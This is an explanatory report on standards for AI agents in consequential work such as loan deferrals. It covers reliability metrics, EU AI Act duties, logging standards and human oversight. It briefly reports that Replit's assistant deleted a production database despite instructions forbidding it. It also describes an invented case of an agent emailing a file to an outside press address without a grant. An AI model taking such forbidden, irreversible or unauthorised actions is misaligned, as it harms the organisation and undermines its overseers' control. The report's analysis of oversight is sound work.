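# Production standards for AI systems in consequential workflows: reliability, evidence preservation and human accountability

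## What is a consequential workflow, and what does it demand of an AI system?

Production standards for AI systems are the requirements a system should meet before and while an organisation relies on it for real work. They matter most when the work leads to a decision about a person, such as a lender refusing a loan, an agency stopping a benefit or an insurer approving an operation. A consequential workflow is a sequence of work steps whose outcome materially affects a person's rights, money, health or opportunities, or is difficult or impossible to reverse. Because it covers outcomes that are hard to reverse, the definition includes work that involves no applicant, such as changing the live software of a payment system. Statutes have their own definitions of "high-risk" systems and "consequential" decisions, and these definitions do not always cover the same cases.

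Many of the systems now entering such work are agents. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in response to text. An agent is an AI system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a database, a payment system or email. An action is anything the agent does that has an effect outside the model. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, classifies a fully scripted workflow as automation, however complicated it is, whereas an agent selects its next step as it goes. The playbook also separates autonomy, the degree to which the agent chooses its own route to a goal, from authority, its permissions to read, write, transact or commit the organisation. A highly autonomous agent can have no permission to transfer money.

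Production means live use on real cases, rather than in a test or demonstration. The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. A bank that builds an agent on another company's model is partly a provider and partly a deployer.

### Advice and action

How good an AI system's output has to be depends on what happens to it next. In some workflows, a person reviews the output before anything takes effect. In others, it takes effect without review, and the first person to notice a mistake may be the one it harmed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reliability requirements should be higher when no one reviews the output. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but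 still be unacceptable when it acts on its own. They credit human checking for the wide adoption of AI coding assistants that are far from perfectly reliable.

US bank supervisors reason in a similar way. *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. Its title is the US government's new term for AI in general. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two arrangements between pure advice and pure action. A human "in the loop" approves each output before it takes effect, while a human "on the loop" watches the system run and has the authority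 and the practical ability to step in.

Having a person act on a system's advice is weaker protection than it may seem. From at least 2011 to October 2016, the US bank Wells Fargo used an automated system that flagged suspected fraudulent deposits for employees to review. The bank usually responded by freezing the customer's entire account, and any others the customer held, for two weeks or more on average. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer-finance law, counted more than one million affected customers in its *Consent Order* (2022), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The software only advised, but when staff act on advice by fixed habit and at that volume, the advice needs nearly as much care as an action would.

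### An example: deferring a loan payment

An imaginary lender uses an agent to handle 1,000 requests a day from borrowers who want to postpone a loan payment. The agent reads the borrower's file, checks eligibility, grants or refuses the deferral, changes the ledger (the lender's record of who owes what and when) and sends the letter. No one reviews a case before the letter goes out. An error rate of 1% means ten wrong outcomes a day, or 2,500 in a year of 250 working days.

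Real lenders have made mistakes at every one of these steps. The CFPB traced the cases below to software, staff and weak controls. They are a good guide to the harm an error causes and who bears it, but they don't show how often an agent would err, because none of them involved a language model.

Errors can start with the file if an agent misses a page or mistakes one borrower's document for another's. Between 2013 and 2018, Wells Fargo wrongly identified about 190 mortgage borrowers as dead, so it never assessed them for a loan modification, a change of terms meant to help borrowers keep up with payments. Without an assessment, they presumably had no refusal to contest.

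One wrong number in the eligibility check can affect thousands of cases. From at least 2011 to April 2018, an error in Wells Fargo's formulas overstated attorneys' fees, and some borrowers who qualified for a modification did not get an offer. The CFPB order covers about 3,200 accounts with wrong outcomes, including wrongful foreclosures, and about $77.2 million in compensation. If a borrower who does not qualify gets a deferral, the lender or the investor who owns the loan is harmed first.

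The next step is the decision, which the agent may not have the authority to make. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Mortgage Servicing Edition* (2024) describes servicers, the companies that collect payments for a loan's owner, that automatically denied some borrowers a payment deferral when the owner's guidelines required them to pass those applications on for review. A language model, unlike a formula, can also answer the same request differently on different occasions. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the others. Similarly, two of the lender's borrowers with identical files could get opposite decisions.

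A company can make a correct decision and still record it incorrectly. Wells Fargo sometimes entered the wrong starting date for a deferment, or left the deferment out of its system, and charged $26.5 million in late fees to more than 688,000 accounts as a result. The fees averaged less than $40 an account, which many people would pay without arguing. The bank also repossessed the cars of borrowers who had made a payment or had an agreement that should have prevented it, and that harm is harder to remedy with a refund.

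Sending the letter has effects of its own. CFPB examiners found servicers that told borrowers they were approved for a relief option before anyone had determined their eligibility, and some of those borrowers were later denied. In the meantime, a borrower may have budgeted around the promise or stopped looking for other help. If the lender's agent sends the letter after a failed ledger entry, the borrower has a promise that the collections department cannot see.

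### The five demands

Five requirements follow from these failures: the agent has to be reliable, something has to enforce its limits, the lender has to keep records, people have to review cases, and a named person has to answer for the outcome.

Reliability comes first because nothing else can make up for a system that is wrong most of the time. The agent should reach the right decision, and reach it consistently for borrowers with the same file, even if one phrases the request oddly. High average accuracy doesn't limit how bad a single action can be. An agent that is right in 99% of cases might still defer every loan in the portfolio in one of the others.

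Limits set that ceiling. The lender writes an operating policy that states what the agent may do, with which data, up to what amount and with whose approval. An enforcement point, a component outside the model that every action must pass through, then allows, blocks or holds each action. It could block any deferral longer than three months, or hold any refusal that is the investor's decision to make. Putting the policy in the agent's instructions does not enforce it. Rabanser and colleagues cite the software company Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. But limits catch only what the policy anticipates, so they would not stop the agent from wrongly refusing an eligible borrower if the refusal was well within every limit.

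Finding that refusal requires a record of what the file contained, which rule the agent applied and what it then did. Without one, the lender cannot establish its error rate, so a claim of reliability rests on trust. Such gaps are common enough that CFPB examiners cited servicers for failing to document actions on borrowers' accounts. Records are useful only if someone reviews them, since a lender could hold complete evidence of 2,500 wrong outcomes and never open it.

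Review means that a person examines a case at a defined point and has the power to change or stop the outcome, for example by holding back a mistaken letter. The reviewer also needs records to check the agent's conclusion against. At five minutes a case, reviewing all 1,000 requests takes 83 hours, more than a full working day for ten people. Reviewing every case is therefore expensive, and reviewing a portion is safe only if the agent is reliable on the rest.

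Finally, somebody has to act on what review finds. Wells Fargo learned of the attorneys' fee error in late 2013, investigated it and concluded that it did not harm borrowers. The bank tried to correct the calculation anyway, but discovered in March 2018 that the correction had not worked. Detecting and investigating the error had not been enough to fix it, though the CFPB order does not identify who was responsible for the formula and so does not show that the delay happened because nobody was.

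Agents make it harder to decide who should act. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point to causes spread over many parties, none of whom controlled every link, and to systems that act faster than people can intervene. They reject the conclusion that nobody is responsible. They trace an agent's "decision" to delete a database back to a permission that one person defined, a training process that another designed and a deployment that a third authorised. An accountable owner is the named person who has authority over a deployed system and must answer for what it does. Appointing one makes that scattered responsibility somebody's job. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in the banking newspaper American Banker, asks whether a bank could name that individual, and not a committee, for every agent in its critical processes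 without first making a phone call. Naming an owner achieves little if that person has no records and no way to stop the agent, because they can then only take the blame.

Short of perfect accuracy, a better agent changes how much of each of the other four demands is sensible, but does not make the four unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues take up a related objection, that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, and accept it only in the limit of perfect accuracy. Suppose the lender's agent were wrong once in 10,000 cases, or once every ten days. Ten full-time reviewers would be a poor way to find that error, but the lender would still need records to establish the error rate and somebody to put right the case that went wrong.

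### Where the demands come from

These demands predate AI. In aviation, as Rabanser and colleagues recount, the DO-178C standard requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically, and certification sets stricter limits for more severe failures, allowing fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires people who perform quality assurance to have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions were put in place. That last check might have caught Wells Fargo's failed correction years earlier.

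Accountants habitually divide power between people. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets the rules for federal agencies, prioritizes controls that prevent an error over those that detect it afterwards. It also lists segregation of duties as a control activity, which means that whoever approves a payment should not also record it, so that a theft or a mistake has to get past two people. The lender's agent approves the deferral, records it and notifies the customer. An accountant would object if a clerk did all three. Separate enforcement and separate records are ways to restore this division of duties.

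Banks have long validated the statistical models they use for lending and risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, describes validating a model, generally before first use, then comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it for as long as it runs. It also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective and the standing to get something changed. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's November framework fills part of that gap but, as Morrison Foerster point out, sets no enforceable requirements.

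One reason for the exclusion is that agents vary between runs. This happens even at a temperature of zero (temperature controls randomness in a model's choice of words), because rounding in the arithmetic and the load on shared servers can change the result. Passing a test once therefore proves less than it would for flight software. Agents also choose their own steps, and Rabanser and colleagues found that they tend to use similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. This makes it harder to audit their conduct against a set procedure. Finally, providers replace models quickly. The 15 models in that study came from three companies in roughly two years, so a bank that spends six months validating a model may be about to retire it when the report is finished.

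Besides these practical difficulties, an agent's reliability is hard to define. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period, under stated conditions. To calculate it, an engineer needs to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will meet and the conditions in which it will operate. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are ill-defined for agents in general, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, may meet any web page or instruction, and works among software and data that keep changing. The lender is better placed because its policy defines a wrong decision fairly well, last year's requests show roughly what next year's will look like, and it can restrict the agent to a handful of tools. But it cannot specify in advance how borrowers will describe their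 troubles, or when the provider will change the model.

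## What do laws and technical standards already require?

Few of the five demands yet bind a lender that puts an agent into production. The most detailed law, the European Union's AI Act, entered into force in August 2024, but its main duties for systems of this kind do not apply until December 2027. Data-protection law already applies. Most documents that explicitly address agents are non-binding guidance or drafts that can still change.

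### Which uses are high-risk in the EU

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the EU's AI Act, shows that the Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is for use in the EU. The Act places most of its requirements on uses that it classes as high-risk. An AI system that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, is high-risk if an outside body has to assess that product. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III.

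*Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists eight areas, including hiring, education, policing, migration and the courts. The area closest to the lender's work covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, judge their eligibility for public benefits, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

Much consequential work falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, which gives examples from draft guidelines on classification, leaves out systems that check whether a health-insurance claim is valid or how much to pay on it. Annex III's entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a European bank could probably run a system like Wells Fargo's deposit screening without meeting any of the high-risk duties. However, the draft guidelines do class software that flags suspicious benefits applications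 as high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment, even though a case handler takes over from there.

The lender would struggle to classify its own agent. The draft guidelines treat a system that scores mortgage applicants as high-risk, but not one that only monitors existing loans for early signs of default or one that handles complaints about a credit decision. An agent that grants deferrals does not exactly match any of these examples. It arguably evaluates creditworthiness if it estimates whether a borrower will be able to resume payments, but arguably does not if it only checks that the loan is a year old and that the borrower has had no earlier deferral. A wrongful refusal hurts the borrower equally in both cases. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 23 June 2026 as the end of the consultation on the guidelines, and the European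 Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still calls them a draft.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. The draft guidelines apply this exception to software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, provided the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports themselves. The exception would therefore no longer be justified if busy officials began to read only the summaries. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the exception never covers a listed system that profiles individuals.

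### What the high-risk duties ask for

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and let the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from a police database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. There is no such list for lending, so a lender could log every database query, leave out the eligibility rule that the agent applied, and still argue that it complied.

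The duty of human oversight falls first on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

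Every item on that list is an ability, and a reviewer at the lender who approves 200 refusals an hour might have them all and use none. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that compliance tests will be complex because it remains difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published guidance on the article. The Act is more exact about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

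Article 15 covers reliability. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises it as a duty to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no figure, so a lender told that its agent is right in, say, 97% of cases would have to decide for itself whether 30 wrong outcomes a day are acceptable. Systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, which could mean, among other things, that accuracy stays stable or that identical cases get the same answer. An agent that is right 97% of the time every month meets the first reading even if it gives two borrowers with identical files opposite answers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges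 and shortcomings in these provisions. The Act leaves the technical side of measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

The deployer also has duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them. The July 2026 amendments softened the Act's general duty to train staff in AI, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the stricter requirement for overseers of high-risk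 systems remains.

Article 26 makes an exception for financial institutions, which satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the EU's existing rules on internal governance. They therefore have no AI-specific monitoring requirement to meet.

Of the five demands, these four articles cover records and review best, reliability in general terms, and the other two hardly at all. None requires an enforcement point outside the model, and Article 26 requires competent overseers but not an accountable owner. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need an independent body to assess compliance before launch, so the provider of a credit-scoring system does its own assessment.

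### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the compliance date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products must comply from 2 August 2028, which the law firm Cooley describes as a twelve-month deferral. The regulation did not postpone the original bans on certain practices, the rules for general-purpose models or the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, all of which already apply.

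A high-risk system that reaches the market before its high-risk duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Later units of the same type and model are also exempt if the first unit reached the market in time. If a provider sold its first deferral agent in November 2027, other lenders could go on buying the same agent for years without the duties ever applying. The recital on this exemption does not settle whether a new underlying model would count as a significant change. This matters because providers replace their models so often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody redesigns them.

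In its recitals, the European Union attributes the delay to missing standards and guidance and to member states' slowness in establishing national authorities. It argues that keeping the original date would not have been worth the extra cost to companies. The timetable supports the complaint about standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Smith, a standards specialist. The draft on logging went out for comment in May 2026, less than three months before the old deadline, and the German edition of the draft on human oversight is dated September 2026, after that deadline. Without an agreed way to measure accuracy, a provider told to reach an "appropriate" level would have had to guess what that meant or keep its product out of Europe.

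One argument against the delay is that companies can meet some duties without a technical standard. A lender can already give reviewers the authority to stop a letter, keep the logs it has, and tell borrowers that an AI system is involved. The EU could have kept Article 26 on its original date and postponed the rest, although deployers would then have lacked the provider instructions they are supposed to use for monitoring. The delay also extends the exemption for older systems to products launched during the additional sixteen months, which gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline. The recitals that justify the delay cover the burden on companies but include no estimate of the harm to people who receive a wrong decision in the meantime.

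The argument that standards are late is therefore fairly strong for Articles 12 and 15, which give little detail without a standard, and weak for most of Article 26. It is even weaker as a reason to exempt private companies indefinitely, since a provider that launched in 2027 could follow the standards once they existed.

### Rules outside the AI Act

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, fills part of the gap. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.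 The lender's agent decides without review, so a European borrower who is refused a deferral could probably invoke Article 22 today.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee click to confirm each automated refusal. The EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in 2023, when it ruled that an automated credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. The AI Act applies whether or not the decision is solely automated, since it also covers listed systems that only make recommendations.

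In the United States, the rules depend on who uses the system. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide for human oversight, offer the people affected a remedy or appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. They had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using systems that fell short unless an official granted a waiver. The memorandum does not bind private lenders. For banks, the April 2026 guidance on model risk replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that replaces a scoring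 formula with an AI agent therefore has less settled supervisory guidance for the agent than for the formula.

In 2024, Colorado's legislature tried to write a general law for private companies. It defined a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets certain services, or on their cost or terms. The services included lending, housing, insurance, health care, education, employment, legal services and essential government services. A deferral changes the terms of a loan, so the lender's agent fits this definition more clearly than it fits the EU's entry on creditworthiness. The governor signed the bill with reservations, and in 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Colorado has been reworking the law since it passed, so the 2024 definition is more useful as an example of how a legislature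 can define a consequential decision than as a guide to what a lender there must do now.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026, comes closest to the five demands. The voluntary framework recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, for example by restricting its tools and permissions. It also recommends that they make people meaningfully accountable, with human approval at important checkpoints, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and equip users to act responsibly. The EU's amending regulation is binding, but it mentions "Agentic AI" in an annex of codes for the bodies that assess conformity, under other emerging technologies.

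### Technical standards

A technical standard is a specification that a committee of experts agrees on and that organisations can choose to follow. In the EU, if the Commission has requested a standard and its reference appears in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal duties it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity.

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually called 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its use of AI. It applies to organisations of any size or sector, and CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) made it a European standard. Because its requirements apply to the organisation, a certificate could show that the lender has a procedure for testing agents and someone in charge of it, but not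 that the deferral agent passes the test.

Two documents have to work together on logging. ISO/IEC 24970, the international one, contains the technical material. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that its European companion, prEN 18229-1, connects that material to Article 12 of the AI Act and is meant to provide the presumption of conformity. Neither was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft after a vote, which closed in February according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). The German standards body, DIN, still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a project in its entry, *Artificial intelligence*.

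VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), published by a German engineering association, summarises an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. Under that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention would all trigger log entries. The entries would record error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalations, along with times and the identity of components and users. The draft prescribed no format. Much of this list concerns malfunctions, but a wrongful refusal can occur without one. If the agent misreads a borrower's income and refuses the deferral, no component has failed and the log shows no error code.

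The European companion is further from completion. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment in May, and its cover states that it may not be referred to as a European Standard. It sets requirements for choosing which events to log and for reassessing that choice over time, so each provider largely decides what to log. It relies on three other documents, on risk management, quality management and logging, that were also drafts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the human-oversight part of the same series as a new draft standard.

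*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) compares three more drafts, all from organisations outside the EU's system, as they stood in September 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote two of them. AI 300-1 covers documentation for datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it would cover the model inside the lender's agent but not the approval step around it. AI 200-2 covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies.

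The third draft, known as AIMS, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols. It covers how an agent proves its identity and obtains permission to act. In AIMS, a separate authorization server that the agent does not control issues grants. A grant is a recorded permission for a stated action, including details such as the recipient and amount. Under the draft, audit records must be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. Each organisation sets the policy that the agent must follow and decides how to test whether it did. An IETF draft creates no legal duty, even where it uses the word "must".

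### An email that nobody can account for

Zhao uses an invented case to show what these texts leave unresolved. A firm has an agent that summarises documents and emails them. The firm says a person approves each email the agent sends to an outsider. In March 2026, the agent emails a file to an outside press address. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window. The mail gateway, a separate system that every outgoing message passes through, shows that the file was delivered. The authorization server has no grant for the email.

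The firm's statement that a person approved the email is true if a click in the chat window counts as approval. If approval requires a grant for this recipient and this file, the statement is false, provided that the server's log is complete. Article 12 requires that events can be recorded but doesn't specify which records establish approval. AIMS goes further than the other texts and states that confirmations such as this click "do not by themselves constitute authorization". But its minimum audit fields include the action requested without details such as the recipient, so an agent's log could meet that minimum and still not show where the file went.

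Zhao argues that the firm must settle four things before anyone looks at the logs: the policy and its version, the actions and period the statement covers, the records that count and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The firm's narrower statement would then be that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March was covered by a grant that a signed-in person had approved beforehand. One email without a grant would disprove it, and a lost server log would leave it undecided. Even complete records could not show what the person who approved a grant had understood.

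The lender would face the same problem if it told a regulator that "a person reviews every refusal". It would have to say whether opening the file counts as a review, and whether the entry that proves the review took place comes from the agent or from a system the agent cannot write to.

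## How is reliability measured, and how reliable are current systems?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give an accuracy figure, but this figure is an average and does not show how failures are distributed across cases. Suppose the lender is choosing between two deferral agents that are both right on 90% of requests. Agent A fails on the same tenth of requests every time, perhaps those from borrowers with several part-time jobs, and never on the others. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any request. The two would treat borrowers differently and need different safeguards.

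Repeating each request distinguishes agent A from agent B. A measure called pass^k is the probability that a system succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task. Agent A succeeds every time on 90% of requests, so its pass^8 is 0.90. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, so its pass^8 is 0.9 to the power of 8, or about 0.43. Another measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. Over eight attempts, agent A stays at 0.90 while agent B is almost certain to succeed at least once, which reverses the ranking. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run eight attempts and keep the one that works, but not a borrower, who normally gets one attempt.

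Outcome consistency is the degree to which a system gives the same result, success or failure, when it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it as (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if the runs split evenly. Agent A scores 1.00 and agent B scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. Using few runs overstates an erratic system's consistency, because some tasks with a 10% failure rate will succeed every time by luck. With five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.71 on average.

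High consistency makes failures easier to manage. The lender could find the pattern in agent A's failures and send the affected borrowers to its staff, which it couldn't do with agent B because those failures have no pattern. But until somebody notices the problem, agent A gives the same people the wrong answer every time they apply.

### Errors over many steps

An agent that reads a file, checks several rules, updates a ledger and writes a letter can fail at any step. If a request takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole request succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20). If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole request succeeds about 36% of the time.

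Independence is a strong assumption. If all the errors fall in the same few requests, such as those with badly scanned files, as many as 99% of requests can still succeed, compared with only 80% if no request contains two errors. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes can also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

The calculation overestimates reliability when the 99% comes from testing each step alone. The Working Prototype's *Build for reliability* describes a study by Microsoft and Salesforce researchers that compared 15 models on the same tasks. Performance fell from around 90% when a model received the whole task in one message to around 65% when the details arrived over several turns, as they usually do with borrowers.

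Correlated errors also make it less useful to have one model check another. Two agents that are each wrong on 10% of requests would both be wrong on only 1% if their errors were independent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that language models often share training data and fail in similar ways. If both agents misread the same files, checking one with the other adds little.

### Four dimensions of reliability

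Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented their framework at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It has twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Besides outcomes, consistency covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money. In the paper's example, a data-analysis agent makes three tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request, which makes it hard to budget for.

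Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. The changes are faults in the agent's tools, different data formats and rewordings of the request. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when borrowers reword their requests scores 0.75. Because the score is a ratio, an agent with low accuracy can still score 1 if its accuracy is equally low in all conditions.

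Predictability is how well an agent can tell how likely it is to be right. After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is and convert the answer to a number, c, between 0 and 1. The outcome, y, is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², so an agent that is 90% confident and wrong loses 0.81 on that task. The score is based on the Brier score from forecasting and combines calibration and discrimination, which the study also measures separately. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. It equals the share of all success-and-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better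 than chance.

Safety has a narrow meaning here, the frequency and severity of rule violations:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity runs from 0.25 for a low-level violation to 1 for a high-level one. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging can hide rare but severe harm, and they treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. If an agent committed a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks, the lender would see ten severe violations a day, but the agent's safety score would still be 0.99. If its other three scores averaged 0.85, including safety would raise the overall score to about 0.89. The safety score is itself an average, so the lender would also need to look at the individual violations.

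### What 15 models scored

The study tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench, which is closer to the lender's work, simulates customer service. The study used its airline tasks, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings under a written policy. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state.

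Benchmarks contain errors too. An earlier review by Cuadron and colleagues found flaws such as wrong answer keys in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the other 26. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the full set and 71.8% on those 26. Some of the difference may be because the removed tasks were harder, but a lender relying on the full set could have rejected the model because of errors in the benchmark.

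The protocol specifies five runs of each task, with temperature at zero where the model allows it. The researchers added five rewordings of each task, some with typos and abbreviations. They also changed the format of the data and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87, averaged over both benchmarks. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, scored lowest. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%. The researchers conclude that two years of development produced only small gains in reliability, though a point of reliability is not equivalent to a point of accuracy. Measured by distance from a perfect score, the most reliable model more than halved Claude 3 Haiku's unreliability and cut its error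 rate by about two-thirds. Reliability still improved less than accuracy by this measure, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

The scores below for six of the models on the verified τ-bench tasks come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the dashboard's pages on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Google's models.

| Model and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording | Share of tasks without a violation |
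|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 88% |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 97% |

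Consistency and robustness are useful only in a system that is usually right. Claude 3 Haiku fails four out of five tasks, yet it is more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its performance does not drop when the request is reworded.

With 26 tasks, small differences in scores mean little. The published accuracies match whole numbers of successes out of 78, which suggests that these scores come from three runs per task instead of five. If so, the gap in outcome consistency between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 amounts to one task.

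GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about one task in 16, with an average severity of 0.6, yet its safety score is 0.96. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the lender's agent also handles money. At GPT-5.5's rate, it would break a rule on about 64 of its 1,000 daily requests.

Results also depend on the kind of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, where there are many more ways to reach an answer. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

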